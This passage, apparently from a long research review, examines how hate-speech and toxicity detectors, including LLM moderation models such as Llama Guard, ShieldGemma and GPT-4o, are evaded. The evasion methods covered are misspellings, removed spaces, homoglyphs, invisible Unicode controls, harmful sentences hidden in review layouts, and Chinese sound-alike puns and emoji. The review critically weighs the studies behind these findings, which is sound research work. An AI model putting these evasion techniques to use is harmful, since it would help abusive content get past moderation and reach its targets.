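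Adversarial training also lowered some scores. Inserted spaces had not lowered the character models' scores at all, but adversarial training took them from 0.75 to 0.71. The three-class logistic regression fell from 0.45 to 0.30 on text with added harmless-class words.

A spell checker worked about as well against typos as adversarial training for the two detectors trained on racist and sexist tweets, raising the CNN+GRU's score from 0.27 to 0.68 and the LSTM's from 0.40 to 0.67. It helped the CNN+GRU trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims much less, raising its score only from 0.23 to 0.43. For the character models, a simpler remedy was to delete every space from both training and test text, which kept their scores between 0.72 and 0.74 regardless of changes in spacing.

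These recoveries are probably somewhat inflated. The test edited only the hateful texts, not the harmless ones, so a detector that learned to treat any digit inside a word as a sign of hate would have scored very well. Training on edited harmless texts should discourage that, but nobody measured whether it did. The table also omits the retrained detectors' scores on unedited hate speech.

### Did Perspective improve?

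Gröndahl and colleagues ran the nine phrases from 2017 through Perspective again, with the same edits. The edited phrases now averaged 0.72, up from 0.14, and "idiiot" scored 0.94. How much this improvement helps a site depends on the site's threshold. At 0.8, the default in the Coral Project's comment software, six of the nine edited phrases would still have gone undetected.

They then removed all the spaces from each phrase and added the word "love", which brought every score down to 0.37 or less. The paper takes its title from this attack, but the word may have contributed little to the drop. In the seven rebuilt detectors, removing spaces had already lowered the word models' scores to zero and the character models' scores to 0.54 and 0.56. Adding "love" lowered the character models' scores only to 0.52 and 0.55. They didn't report the two edits separately for Perspective.

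Kahu and Ahuja did test removing spaces alone. Their paper appeared in 2025, but its references suggest the experiments date from around 2019. They used 20,705 tweets and counted how many dropped out of Perspective's toxic range, which they set at 0.66 and above. Removing spaces moved 79.8% of all the tweets out of that range, and replacing spaces with underscores moved 78.5%. Typos in the two most toxic words moved 31.2%, which is close to the 2018 result, where three of the nine edited phrases fell below the same cut-off. The full set includes tweets that were never in the toxic range, so the rates among toxic tweets were higher.

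Kahu and Ahuja also found that the 2017 examples now received high scores. By contrast, Alexiou and Mertoguno (*Not-in-Perspective*, 2026) say that Perspective "has not significantly improved" since 2017. The two findings are compatible because Alexiou and Mertoguno tested the effect of adding "not" and didn't test misspellings. In their example, the fragment "not an idiot" scored 0.932. Perspective seems to have become better at recognising altered insults but remained poor at handling negation. Neither result provides much evidence about spacing, where the existing evidence is old and bad. The service closes at the end of December, so there is little time left to update it.

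### Hiding only the word that matters

Altering every word, as Gröndahl and colleagues did, understates how well a detector would perform against a real abuser, while altering one word at random overstates it. To find a realistic test between these extremes, Aggarwal and Zesch asked three graduates, all active on social media, to imagine getting 100 hateful tweets past a filter and to mark the three words in each that they would disguise first. The three largely agreed, with a score of 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

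Aggarwal and Zesch turned the answers into a ranked list and disguised the highest-ranked word in each test post. They did this with 12 kinds of edit, including dropped and swapped letters, leetspeak, stars, and hyphens or spaces between all the letters. They compared the result with other ways of choosing the word. These are the losses on one dataset, the tweets of Davidson and colleagues, averaged over all the edits and 12 kinds of detector:

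| Words altered | Relative loss in F1, hate class |
|---|---|
| All words longer than three letters | 16% |
| The word people would hide first | 13% |
| The word that most influenced an LSTM detector | 13% |
| The first word found in a list of hateful terms | 11% |
| A random noun, verb, adjective or adverb | 5% |
| A random word | 3% |

Hiding the one word a person picked did as much damage as hiding one chosen with inside knowledge of a detector, and about four-fifths as much as altering everything. This is the most useful result of the older work, because an ordinary user needs no technical skill to choose a target. It rests on a single dataset, the one that also supplied the 100 tweets. On the other three datasets, Aggarwal and Zesch had no list from people, and hiding the word chosen with the LSTM did much less damage (10% to 16%) than altering everything (26% to 35%).

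The losses are relative, so 13% would reduce an F1 of 0.50 to about 0.44, still far above the zeros of 2018. The difference is partly because these tests altered one word instead of all of them. Most of the detectors also represented a word by the runs of characters inside it, so a misspelt insult remained partly recognisable. The average also includes edits that had little chance of working, such as alternating capitals, which most of the detectors undid by converting the text to lower case.

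Putting hyphens or spaces between all the letters caused the largest losses on three of the four datasets, at 16% to 25%. Dropping one letter or swapping two caused losses of 9% to 13%. Aggarwal and Zesch suspect that this is related to how detectors handle parts of words, but they didn't test it. The most damaging edits are also among the easiest to undo, since a simple rule can find a run of single letters joined by hyphens. DistilBERT, the only transformer in the study and the best detector, was most sensitive to the same choices of which word to edit as the older models.

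### What an 88% success rate can mean

*Analyzing Adversarial Strategies and Countermeasures for Cyberbullying Detection* (Juarez, Abdukhamidov and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher success rates, up to 88% for word-level edits and 44% for character-level ones, against detectors trained on posts from Instagram, Twitter and Vine. The word-level attack substitutes synonyms and the character-level attack uses homoglyphs, so neither relies on misspellings. Both attacks query the detector repeatedly and keep the changes that lower its confidence.

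The 88% is weak evidence about cloaking. In one of the paper's own examples, the program replaces a vulgar insult to a president with the word "controversial". This removes the insult, so a detector that changes its answer is arguably right. The attack also counts as a success when it makes a harmless post look like bullying, and the paper doesn't separate the two directions, so the 88% is not the share of abusive posts that got through.

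Juarez and colleagues call the 44% an outlier, yet their results table contains a higher value, 49%, for one detector on Twitter. The table also has blanks where character edits produced words outside a detector's vocabulary, because the researchers considered the attack inapplicable in those cases. But someone hiding an insult often wants to produce a word the detector doesn't know. The blanks cover every test of the LSTM and the Instagram test of CyberBERT, a fine-tuned transformer, so some of the most vulnerable cases may be missing.

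The synonym comparison is more reliable because it has no missing values. Synonyms succeeded against CyberBERT in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with 87% or 88% for a GRU network. But some simpler models were just as robust. Synonyms succeeded in only 3% to 14% of cases against one nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a post according to the most similar training posts. However, this classifier was a worse detector on unedited Instagram posts, with an F1 of 0.56 against CyberBERT's 0.75.

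### A deployed filter

Detectors on live platforms may differ considerably from those in laboratories. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, which the streaming site Twitch offers for filtering live chat. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they sent messages through channels that only they could see, with the filters at their strictest setting.

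The spelling test used 50 offensive fragments. GPT-4o wrote sentences around each one, first unaltered and then with six kinds of edit. AutoMod blocked all 50 unaltered fragments. It blocked 42% when they were respelled to sound the same, 22% with added spaces, 20% with added punctuation and 4% with some letters masked by symbols. However, it caught nearly every version of a few very common slurs.

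Fifty fragments is a small sample, so the gap between 22% and 20% is a single message. The sentence around the fragment also changed with each edit, so the wording may account for some of the difference. But a fall from 100% to 42% or less is far too large to come from the wording alone. Other results from the same audit explain it by showing that AutoMod depends heavily on particular words, so it loses most of its evidence when someone respells one. AutoMod flagged only 22% of hateful messages overall, but when Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful posts it had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs, it flagged all of them. It also blocked at least 89.5% of harmless sentences that used sensitive terms in a positive or educational way.

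So the weakness seen in 2017 still existed in working systems in 2025. On this evidence, AutoMod behaved much like a word list that includes some variants, although Twitch describes it as machine learning.

### Transformers and large language models

None of the seven detectors that Gröndahl and colleagues attacked was a transformer, so a transformer wouldn't necessarily score near zero as they did. A transformer that splits text into parts of words doesn't turn a whole comment into one unknown token when its spaces are removed.

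Heavy noise still lowers classifiers' scores. Abusager and Saquer (2026), in *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 3,000 hateful tweets. Its F1 fell from 97.5% to 76.2% when they deleted 15% of the characters at random, to 79.0% when they substituted 15%, and to 81.2% when they inserted 15%. At 5%, it stayed above 92% in all three cases. However, the model only had to sort the hateful tweets by whether they concerned religion, age, gender, ethnicity or something else, so the study doesn't show how much hate would pass as harmless.

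The study allows a rough comparison between misspelling a word and removing it. Deleting 5% of characters damages about 23% of five-letter words, and it lowered the score to 92.6%. Deleting 20% of whole words lowered it to 91.3%. Misspelling a word therefore seems to have hurt this model's score no more than removing it, whereas misspellings did more harm than missing words in older experiments with BERT. Abusager and Saquer also report that slang had no effect, but the score was identical whether they tried to replace 10%, 20% or 30% of the words, probably because their program found very few words to replace.

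Models can also learn to handle scrambled spelling. Sperduti trained versions of BERT from scratch, some on clean Wikipedia text and some on text with scrambled inner letters. The scrambling reduced performance less than expected.

Large language models often recover the intended word. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) asked several LLMs for the standard form of unconventional spellings. Most of the models got every one right, and only a small model, Gemma 2 2B, scored below 90%. However, the prompt identified each spelling as a variant, which a moderation system would have to detect on its own.

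Wei and colleagues tested three Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. They compared each model's internal state after a scrambled word with its state after the correct word, scoring an exact match as 1. When a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, the match was almost perfect by the last layer. When all the inner letters were scrambled, it reached only about 0.5. Hiding the rest of the sentence made hardly any difference, so these models recovered a word mostly from its own letters. In the largest model, the match for heavily scrambled words got worse in the later layers, as if the state had come to represent a different meaning. All the test words had at least ten letters. Most insults are shorter, so they have fewer letters left in place after scrambling.

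Models differ a good deal in how well they understand disguised words. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) tested LLMs on derogatory Bangla words with altered spacing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still understood 88.7% of them, while GPT-4o mini understood 64.2%, down 26 percentage points from normal spelling. The percentages fit a list of 53 words, so one word changes a score by almost two points, but that is too little to explain the 24-point gap between the models. Bangla has its own script and far less training text than English, so results in English would probably be better.

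These three studies measured understanding, but a model that recovers a word can still misjudge the sentence. The best evidence on labelling is indirect. GPT-6 Sol's score on HateCheck, which includes sentences with altered spelling, implies fewer than 100 mistakes in the whole suite. Even if all of them were misspelt insults, the model would still far outperform any detector from 2018. But HateCheck has been public for years, so current models may have seen its sentences in training.

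## Look-alike letters, invisible characters and layout

Anyone reading closely can see that an insult is misspelt, but other edits are barely visible on screen or not visible at all. These edits still change a detector's input, because it receives the numbers that encode the characters rather than the shapes on screen.

### The same word in different code

Unicode, the standard behind almost all digital text, gives each character a number called a code point, usually written with the prefix "U+". The Latin "a" is U+0061 and the Cyrillic "а" is U+0430. Fonts supply the shape for each code point, and most draw these two letters alike. If the "o" in "idiot" is replaced with the Cyrillic letter that looks like it, a reader sees the usual word, but a program comparing it with the Latin spelling finds that only four of the five code points match. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms*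 (2025) points out that software can easily tell any two different character sequences apart, while people may find it very hard.

Homoglyphs can also come from the same alphabet. For example, a lowercase "l" and a capital "I" are nearly identical in some fonts (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, *Bad Characters*, 2021).

Some edits add code points instead of replacing them. A combining mark puts an accent on the letter before it, so "ü" can be one code point or a "u" followed by a combining mark. Unicode defines these two forms as equivalent, but a program that hasn't converted one to the other treats them as different strings. Zero-width characters take up no space, so "idiot" with one inside has six code points but still looks like five letters. Text-direction controls, which exist for mixing right-to-left scripts such as Hebrew and Arabic with English, can make letters appear in a different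 order from the stored one. Deletion controls such as backspace can remove a stored letter from the display, although the detector still receives it.

A writer can also use layout to convey a message, by scattering its words through a longer text and making them stand out with position, bold type or colour.

| Edit | What the detector receives | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyph | A different code point | The same letter or nearly, depending on the font |
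| Combining mark | An extra code point | An accent; no change if it only re-encodes an accented letter |
| Zero-width character | An extra code point | No change in English |
| Text-direction control | Letters in another order, plus the controls | No change |
| Deletion control | Extra letters, plus the controls | No change, if the software carries out the deletion |
| Layout | The message scattered through other words | A visible pattern |

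Zero-width characters change how text is displayed in some languages. In Persian, one of them distinguishes the word for "a letter" from the word for "names", and the normal Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" needs another. Their presence alone is therefore not evidence of evasion.

Most of these edits harm a detector in the same way misspellings do. According to Boucher and colleagues, they leave the detector with unknown tokens, rare tokens or pieces of words.

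### Cyrillic letters in real tweets

For *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Cooper, Surdeanu and Blanco (2023) built the Offensive Tweets with Homoglyphs dataset, which contains 90,788 tweets with offensive English words spelled using look-alike letters. They took 41 words that college students had ranked as the most offensive in American English, replaced the letters with Cyrillic homoglyphs, and searched Twitter in December 2022 for the resulting 247 spellings. Of these, 156 returned at least one tweet, the oldest from February 2009.

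The tweets averaged 17 non-Latin characters, not counting emoji. Annotators judged 92% of a random sample of 700 to be in English, so most of these characters were probably look-alikes and many writers must have altered far more than one word. Because of these characters, Twitter's own language software labelled only 21% of the sample as English and 60% as Czech, which doesn't use Cyrillic. A platform that chooses a detector by language could send such tweets to the wrong one.

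Two annotators labelled 40% of the sample as hate speech and 98% as offensive. Nearly nine in ten of the hateful tweets were misogynistic. The search covered only offensive words, so the 40% is not an estimate for look-alike text in general.

Cooper and colleagues then tested seven transformer detectors, all trained at least partly on hate speech from social media. On the tweets as posted, their F1 scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.52. A detector that flagged every tweet would have scored 0.57. The weakest detector caught 2% of the hateful tweets. Changing the look-alikes back to Latin letters raised the scores to between 0.59 and 0.71. The look-alikes therefore caused much of the failure, but the detectors weren't good at classifying the tweets in plain spelling either.

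Training the detectors on these tweets helped more. Cooper and colleagues split the 700 tweets into five parts, trained each detector on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been tested. On tweets that still contained the look-alikes, five of the detectors scored 0.86 to 0.88 and another scored 0.77. The last scored only 0.41, perhaps because its original training data covered kinds of hate that were rare in this sample.

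These gains can't all come from learning to read homoglyphs, because after training the best detectors did better on disguised tweets than any of the seven had done before training on the same tweets in plain letters. They probably also learned which slurs recur in this sample and what its annotators counted as hate. Training on the plain-letter version would have separated the two effects, but Cooper and colleagues trained only on the disguised original. The full dataset averages nearly three tweets per author, so similar posts by one person may also have been in both the training and test sets.

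A trained model may make fewer mistakes on look-alikes than on some other visible edits. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), a BERT-type model trained on disguised Korean text misclassified 29% of texts with visual look-alikes, 35% of those with altered spacing or syllables, and 36% of those with added symbols and emoji. These rates include any mistakes the model would have made on plain text.

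### VIPER and the amount of disguise

Tweets from real users show what people write, but a tester can't adjust how heavily they are disguised. Graded visual tests began with VIPER (short for "visual perturber"), a program introduced in *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) that lets testers set the level of disguise. VIPER replaces each character independently with probability *p*, choosing the replacement at random from up to 20 look-alike characters.

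A word of *n* letters stays intact with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a five-letter word such as "idiot", the probability is 59% when *p* is 0.1 and 8% when *p* is 0.4.

Eger and colleagues defined visual neighbours in three ways. The first method draws every character as a 24-by-24-pixel picture and compares the pixels, so it sometimes replaces a letter with a different one, such as "h" with "b". The second uses the official Unicode descriptions, so "a" can become any character described as a version of small "a". The third and easiest gives each letter one fixed accent. The researchers used all three methods to test people and the last two to test models.

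They tested each model at increasing values of *p* and divided each score by the model's score on clean text, which gives a curve instead of a single pass-or-fail result. Later researchers reused the program, and *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* uses it as a baseline at *p* = 0.1 and 0.4.

Of the four language tasks Eger and colleagues tested, detecting toxic comments suffered least. The score fell by 30% only when *p* reached 0.9. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the score was the probability that a detector rates a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5, so a detector that starts near 1 can lose only about half its score before it is no better than guessing. VIPER also altered the harmless comments. If every comment's rating had fallen below a site's threshold but the order had stayed the same, the detector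 would have flagged nothing and its score wouldn't have changed.

Individual comments were more sensitive. At *p* = 0.1, with neighbours chosen by description, 24% of toxic comments received a lower toxicity score, while only 3% of harmless ones received a higher score. Any decrease counted, so the toxic comments with lower scores didn't necessarily escape detection. In just over half of them, VIPER had altered at least one word from a list of 20 offensive words, but without the same figure for the comments whose scores didn't fall, it is hard to tell how much those words matter.

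The models' curves were almost identical for the accents and the more varied replacements, although people found the accents easier to read. A model receives a slightly accented letter and a strange-looking one alike as different code points, so making the text harder for people to read does not help an abuser evade the detector.

Evasion can level off as more characters are disguised. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a similar curve for a different task, detecting AI-written text. Replacing 5% of the characters with homoglyphs got 13% of texts past a RoBERTa detector, and replacing either 20% or 30% got 41% past it. If evasion of offensive-language detectors levels off in the same way, a test at one high replacement rate will miss the range where most of the change happens.

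### Edits that leave no trace

Boucher and colleagues tested an IBM toxicity classifier on 250 toxic sentences from Wikipedia comments, with up to five hidden edits in each. Homoglyphs, text-direction controls and deletion controls reduced its performance by up to 75%. Zero-width characters had no effect, most likely because the tokeniser discards them. In one example, hidden deletions lowered the toxicity score of "You are a coward and a fool" from 96.8% to 8.2% without visibly changing the sentence.

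The 75% comes from a search program that used the classifier's probabilities to keep the edits that worked best for each sentence, so five random edits would not have the same effect. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, explains that the results average the best edit found for each sentence in a short search, so a longer search might have done more damage. The test used only toxic sentences and did not measure how often such edits would make harmless text look toxic.

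They repeated the experiment on Perspective with 50 sentences and concluded that it was vulnerable too, but published the result only as a graph.

Some of these edits are impractical for an ordinary commenter. Most software doesn't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so someone using deletion control characters generally has to send the raw code directly to the detector. Homoglyphs survive copying and pasting, and the tweets that Cooper and colleagues collected show that people already use them.

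### Messages drawn in the layout

In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, by contrast, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) made the offensive words easy to see. They placed short harmful sentences inside five-star reviews of hotels, films and other products and used position and visual emphasis to guide the reader to the hidden message. They combined six placements, three ways of dividing the words and six visual styles into 108 layouts.

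Yang and colleagues tested people in two rounds. In the first, 120 participants saw pairs of passages containing the same harmful message in different layouts and chose the one that made it easier to recognise. The researchers kept the 21 layouts that did best. In the second round, 250 participants each read 21 reviews on a phone, said whether they had noticed anything harmful, and typed out what they had seen. By participants' own reports, recognition averaged 83%. After the researchers checked the typed answers, the average was 80%, ranging from 72% to 92% depending on the layout.

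In separate surveys with only harmless reviews, people wrongly reported harmful content about 3% of the time, so the high recognition rates don't come from a habit of answering yes. But the participants knew they were looking for harmful content, and someone scrolling through reviews would probably notice less.

Yang and colleagues then ran each detector once on each sentence, using the layout that people had recognised best, at 92%. The table shows the share of insults each detector caught.

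| Detector | Insults alone | Insults hidden in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 45% | 0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 61% | 12% |
| Perspective | 62% | 2% |
| Enkrypt AI | 65% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75% | 1% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 78% | 1% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 78% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92% | 10% |

The results were similar for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Azure did best overall but caught no more than 17% of any category. Yang and colleagues report detection below 1% across the systems they evaluated when an attacker could try three layouts, but four older BERT-type classifiers, which they tested separately, caught 12% to 16%.

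Much of this gap probably comes from the surrounding reviews. Mixing harmful sentences into harmless text got about 70% of them past Perspective without any visual styling, which fits what Gröndahl and colleagues found when they added harmless words. With highlighting, the figure was 99%. It is hard to see how highlighting itself could cause the increase, because a detector that receives plain text doesn't get colour or highlighting unless the markup is included. People had the highlighting to guide them, so their task wasn't quite the same as the detectors'.

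None of the detectors is from the current generation. GPT-6 Sol's high score on HateCheck is a poor guide to how the model would do on hidden messages of this kind, because HateCheck contains none.

Yang and colleagues also ran an automatic homoglyph attack on their harmful sentences. It got 10% of them past GPT-4o, 23% past Llama Guard 3 and 33% past Perspective. These figures appear to include sentences the detectors would have missed anyway. The results for unedited sentences imply that these detectors already missed about 6%, 15% and 28%, so the homoglyphs may have added only 4 to 9 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the two sets of results don't seem to cover exactly the same sentences. For ShieldGemma 9B, the share missed was even lower with homoglyphs (38%) than without them (46%).

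Even so, this is much less damage than Cooper and colleagues found. These detectors are newer, and Cooper's tweets were heavily disguised, with an average of 17 non-Latin characters each. A few swapped letters may no longer hurt a good detector much, but these results are weak evidence about text in which most letters are look-alikes.

### Who can still read it

Heavy visual edits make text harder to read, though perhaps less than one would expect. Eger and colleagues asked six university staff and students to copy out sentences that VIPER had altered. Even at *p* = 0.8, the participants recovered at least 93% of the characters on average. They perfectly copied 75% of the sentences with only the easy accents and 72.5% of the unaltered ones, so the accents seem to have caused almost no trouble.

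With a 7% error rate per character, a reader would get a five-letter word completely right only about 70% of the time if the errors were spread evenly. The errors actually clustered, and numbers were especially hard to recover. The test measured errors in careful copying but not reading speed. Decoding a line of odd letters almost certainly takes longer than reading a normal one, and a person scrolling through comments may not bother to do it.

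Layouts can also fail. In the first round of Yang and colleagues' study, masking letters with underscores made the message hardest to recognise under nearly every arrangement. The reader's device matters too, because the screen usually shows a placeholder when a font has no shape for a character. A disguise that displays correctly on the writer's phone may be full of boxes on someone else's.

Screen readers, which speak text aloud for blind people, work from code points, as detectors do. Depending on the software and its settings, a screen reader may mispronounce, spell out or skip a word that looks normal on screen. The reading tests by Eger and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues relied on sight, so they can't show how often this happens. An insult in look-alike letters that sighted readers understand may therefore be meaningless to people who use screen readers, and a harmless post in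 decorative letters can be inaccessible to them too.

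## Sound-alike words and emoji across languages

Unlike look-alike letters, which preserve a word's appearance, sound-alikes preserve only its pronunciation. In Chinese, the substitutes are usually ordinary characters, so a program that searches for foreign letters or invisible codes finds nothing to repair.

### Syllables, tones and digits

A Chinese character normally stands for one syllable. Pinyin, the official system for writing Mandarin in Latin letters, spells the syllable and marks its tone, the pitch pattern that distinguishes otherwise identical syllables. Mandarin has thousands of characters in common use but only about 400 syllables if you ignore tone, so most characters share their toneless pinyin with many others.

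Two Mandarin words are perfect homophones if their consonants, vowels and tones all match. For example, 废物 (*fèiwù*, "waste", used of a worthless person) sounds exactly like 沸物, "boiling stuff". Near-homophones differ slightly. The digit 4 (*sì*) and the word for "die" (*sǐ*) have different tones, and speakers of some dialects merge consonants such as *n* and *l*. Digits often stand for sounds in friendly messages too, such as "88" (*bā bā*) for "bye-bye". Writers can also use Latin letters to spell a word in pinyin or give only its initials.

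Most people type Chinese by entering pinyin and choosing from a list of characters, so picking the wrong homophone is also a common mistake. A detector that treated every sound-alike as a sign of abuse would flag typos and harmless puns.

A misspelling such as "idiiot" usually breaks into fragments unfamiliar to a detector, but 沸物 ("boiling stuff"), which sounds like the insult 废物 ("good-for-nothing"), consists of two familiar characters with a different meaning. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) quotes a comment that compares someone to water, which is still "boiling stuff" after it boils. The writer built the whole sentence around the pun, so it makes sense as written, and only a reader who hears 废物 notices the insult.

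### Emoji as pictures and as sounds

An emoji can replace a word because of what it shows or because of how its name sounds. The Chinese slang for a fawning admirer, roughly "simp", literally means "licking dog", and people write it as a tongue emoji followed by a dog emoji. A grass emoji can stand for a common swear word because the Chinese word for "grass" sounds nearly the same. A list of emoji meanings would help a detector interpret the first example but not the second.

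Tests of this kind go back to *Hatemoji* (2022), in which Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues combined a test suite for emoji-based hate with examples designed to fool a detector. Xiao and colleagues cite it as a precedent for ToxiCloakCN, which extends the idea to Chinese and to emoji that stand for sounds.

One sentence writes "simp" as two emoji and "doesn't deserve" as another, then uses the English word "house" for the similar-sounding Chinese *hǎo sǐ*, "a good death". The human annotators understood it, but GPT-4o found no clear context and judged it harmless. Another sentence uses an emoji for "not" in a sarcastic warning to women that getting close to a certain kind of man will make them unhappy. GPT-4o labelled it offensive, but for the wrong reason: it took the sentence to mean that women need men to be happy.

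### ToxiCloakCN before and after publication

ToxiCloakCN starts from 4,582 Chinese sentences, 2,293 of them offensive and 2,289 harmless. Every offensive sentence contains an entry from a list of swearwords, and Xiao and colleagues favoured harmless sentences that contain one too. A word list therefore has little chance of telling the two groups apart even in the unedited text, because it flags much of both. The published table omits the word list and its doubtful score of 0.003 on sound-alikes.

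GPT-4o's results also changed between the June 2024 preprint and the version published that November. The table gives its macro F1 for Chinese and English prompts.

| Text | Chinese prompt, preprint | Chinese prompt, published | English prompt, preprint | English prompt, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.796 | 0.796 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Sound-alikes | 0.727 | 0.638 | 0.709 | 0.677 |
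| Emoji | 0.754 | 0.660 | 0.621 | 0.610 |

With a Chinese prompt, sound-alikes lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.069 in the preprint and by 0.158, more than twice as much, in the published version. Random guessing on a balanced set would score about 0.5, so the published drop is more than half of the model's advantage over guessing.

A change in the test probably explains part of this. In the preprint, a program replaced 30% of the characters in each sentence, choosing from words in a homophone dictionary. According to the published description, Xiao and colleagues replaced every listed swearword and then a random 30% of the characters, which guarantees that the edit hides the insulting word. This should make the test harder, as choosing the right word did in Aggarwal and Zesch's English experiments. But it can't explain everything, because some scores went up. LLaMA-3-8B with an English prompt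 rose from 0.637 to 0.650 on sound-alikes and from 0.634 to 0.664 on emoji.

Parts of the published paper seem to be left over from the preprint. The table lists GPT-4o's emoji score as 0.660 and the drop as 5.28%, but 5.28% is the drop from 0.796 to the old score of 0.754. The drop to 0.660 is 17%. The paper also states that Chinese prompts consistently beat English ones on Chinese text. This was true of every model in the preprint, but in the published table, three of the four LLMs do better on sound-alikes with an English prompt. Anyone who cites ToxiCloakCN should therefore say which version a figure comes from.

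In both the preprint and the published version, GPT-4o's performance drops more with sound-alikes when the prompt is in Chinese and more with emoji when it is in English. For the smaller models, the edit that hurts more can differ between versions. With either prompt, LLaMA-3-8B does worse on emoji than on sound-alikes in the preprint but better in the published version.

With a Chinese prompt, GPT-4o also had the highest score on unedited text, 0.096 ahead of the next best model, a version of Qwen that Xiao and colleagues had fine-tuned on COLD, a Chinese dataset of offensive comments. On the published sound-alikes, GPT-4o scored 0.638, slightly below the fine-tuned Qwen's 0.650.

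The program edited harmless sentences as well as offensive ones, which is good test design but means that the fall in macro F1 from 0.796 to 0.638 doesn't show how many more insults got through. Xiao and colleagues chose the 30% rate because heavier editing made sentences unintelligible, but their evidence that people can read the edited sentences consists of two students' explanations of selected examples. The model may therefore have failed on some sentences that many readers couldn't decode either. On the other hand, the program applied fixed rules. Unlike Chinese attacks that adapt to feedback, it never tried another spelling after a detector caught the first.

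### What people wrote on RedNote

Guo and colleagues avoided artificial edits by collecting 500 real comments, each containing a sound-alike, from RedNote, a Chinese social network also known as Xiaohongshu. Half are offensive, and the rest are mostly jokes and typos. Three native speakers labelled each comment independently and agreed closely. The researchers left out comments that made no sense without their context. They picked the comments by hand to fit their categories, so the collection can't show how common such disguises are on RedNote. Other researchers have studied how common they are on Weibo.

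OpenAI's o3-mini did best of the seven models, with an F1 of 0.672. It caught 54.4% of the offensive comments, and 88% of its flags were correct. GPT-4o caught only 43.6% but wrongly flagged just 6 of the 250 harmless comments. Results on these benign controls show that the models did not treat odd wording as abuse in itself; their main problem was missing insults.

The 0.672 is o3-mini's F1 for the offensive class alone. On a balanced set, a detector that flags everything would score 0.667, so o3-mini barely beat it on this measure, although its accuracy was 73% against 50%. The 0.672 also can't be compared with the macro F1 scores from ToxiCloakCN. Recalculated from the reported errors, macro F1 would be 0.72 for o3-mini and 0.68 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's 0.68 falls between its preprint and published scores on artificial sound-alikes with a Chinese prompt.

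Guo and colleagues did not test plain versions of the same comments, so their results can't show how much of the failure comes from the disguise.

The results differ by type of replacement. The last column shows the F1 a detector would get for each type by flagging every comment.

| Replacement | Offensive comments | Harmless comments | F1, Qwen2.5-72B | F1, flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
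| Other Chinese characters | 169 | 183 | 0.574 | 0.649 |
| Latin letters | 50 | 37 | 0.891 | 0.730 |
| Digits | 13 | 19 | 0.741 | 0.578 |
| A mixture | 18 | 11 | 0.875 | 0.766 |

Replacing Chinese characters with other Chinese characters was clearly the hardest type for the model, probably because the result often reads as a normal sentence. Latin-letter replacements were much easier. Many of them are stock abbreviations common on the Chinese internet, so a model may have learned them as words. The figures for digits and mixtures are based on fewer than 20 offensive comments each and could easily change with another sample.

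Guo and colleagues expected near-homophones to be harder than perfect ones, since a model can't just match the pronunciation, but scores were higher on near-homophones. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 0.710 on near-homophones and 0.485 on perfect ones. They attribute this to the small number of perfect homophones, but the share of offensive comments in each group is a better explanation. Of the comments with near-homophones, 57% were offensive, compared with 30% of those with perfect ones. A detector that flagged every comment would have F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.46, almost the same gap. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which kind is harder to detect.

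### When reasoning makes detection worse

Guo and colleagues found that all five models they tested did worse with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.597 to 0.533 and Qwen2.5-72B's from 0.662 to 0.616.

One comment reads "This building is sheltered from the wind" but sounds like "This idiot has gone crazy". GPT-4o's written reasoning described it as an ordinary description containing no homophones with an offensive meaning, even though the prompt had warned that the text might contain homophones. The reasoning started from the literal meaning, which was coherent, so nothing in it prompted a search for a second meaning.

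Part of the fall reflects greater caution about labeling comments offensive. With chain-of-thought prompting, Qwen2.5-72B missed 28 more offensive comments but raised 23 fewer false alarms, so its accuracy fell only from 71.8% to 70.6%. GPT-4o missed 16 more and raised the same number of false alarms, so nothing offset its extra misses.

Reasoning doesn't always hurt, though. The two models with the highest F1, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, were trained to reason before answering. QwQ-32B scored 0.670, compared with 0.627 for Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size given a standard prompt. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Current models reason far better and may find many more of the puns.

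### The dispute over pinyin

If a disguise keeps a word's sound, giving the model that sound might undo the disguise. Both Chinese teams tried this by adding pinyin to the text. Xiao and colleagues wrote that it reduced performance on sound-alikes in all models, while Guo and colleagues reported that it recovered much of the lost accuracy.

The tables of Xiao and colleagues don't support their own statement. In the preprint, GPT-4o improved with both prompts. In the published version, adding pinyin raised four of the eight combinations of model and prompt and lowered the other four. The largest change was a gain, from 0.547 to 0.643 for Mistral-7B with a Chinese prompt. These are the results for GPT-4o, the only model that both teams tested:

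| Text | Prompt | Without pinyin | With pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiCloakCN sound-alikes, preprint | Chinese | 0.727 | 0.741 |
| ToxiCloakCN sound-alikes, preprint | English | 0.709 | 0.719 |
| ToxiCloakCN sound-alikes, published | Chinese | 0.638 | 0.630 |
| ToxiCloakCN sound-alikes, published | English | 0.677 | 0.689 |
| ToxiCloakCN unedited | Chinese | 0.796 | 0.763 |
| ToxiCloakCN unedited | English | 0.764 | 0.761 |
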